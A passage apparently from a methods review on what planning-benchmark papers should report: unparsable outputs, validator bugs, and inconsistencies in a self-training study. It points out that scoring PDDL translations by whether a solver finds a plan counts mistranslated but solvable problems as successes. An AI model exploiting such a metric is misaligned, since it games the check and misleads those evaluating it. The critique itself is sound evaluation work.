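| New problems, with results by category | Belcamino and colleagues report twelve domains separately, two of them new |

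The protocol also requires the best and final versions of the model, the share of outputs the verifier couldn't parse, and the published verdicts and code. For a plan filter, it should also include crashes and timeouts.

The missing error rates matter less in planning benchmarks than they would elsewhere, because the PDDL file defines the task and the main risk is a bug in VAL, the plan validator. A company that trained a warehouse planner the same way would also need to show that its PDDL file described the warehouse accurately.

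A score separate from the filter matters more when the model writes the PDDL itself. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), a model translates English descriptions into PDDL, and both the training signal and the main measure of success are whether Fast Downward finds a plan within 60 seconds. *Planetarium* found problems that were solvable but mistranslated, and this test would count them as successes.

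Even a fairly complete report can leave basic questions open. Corrêa and colleagues write in their main text that they fine-tuned each generation from the previous one, but in their appendix that they started from the original model every time. They also mention running up to ten generations without signs of collapse, but give no figures for the last five. Readers can resolve such questions if the code is published, and can do some of the auditing themselves if the outputs are published, as they did with the "apply?" proofs.
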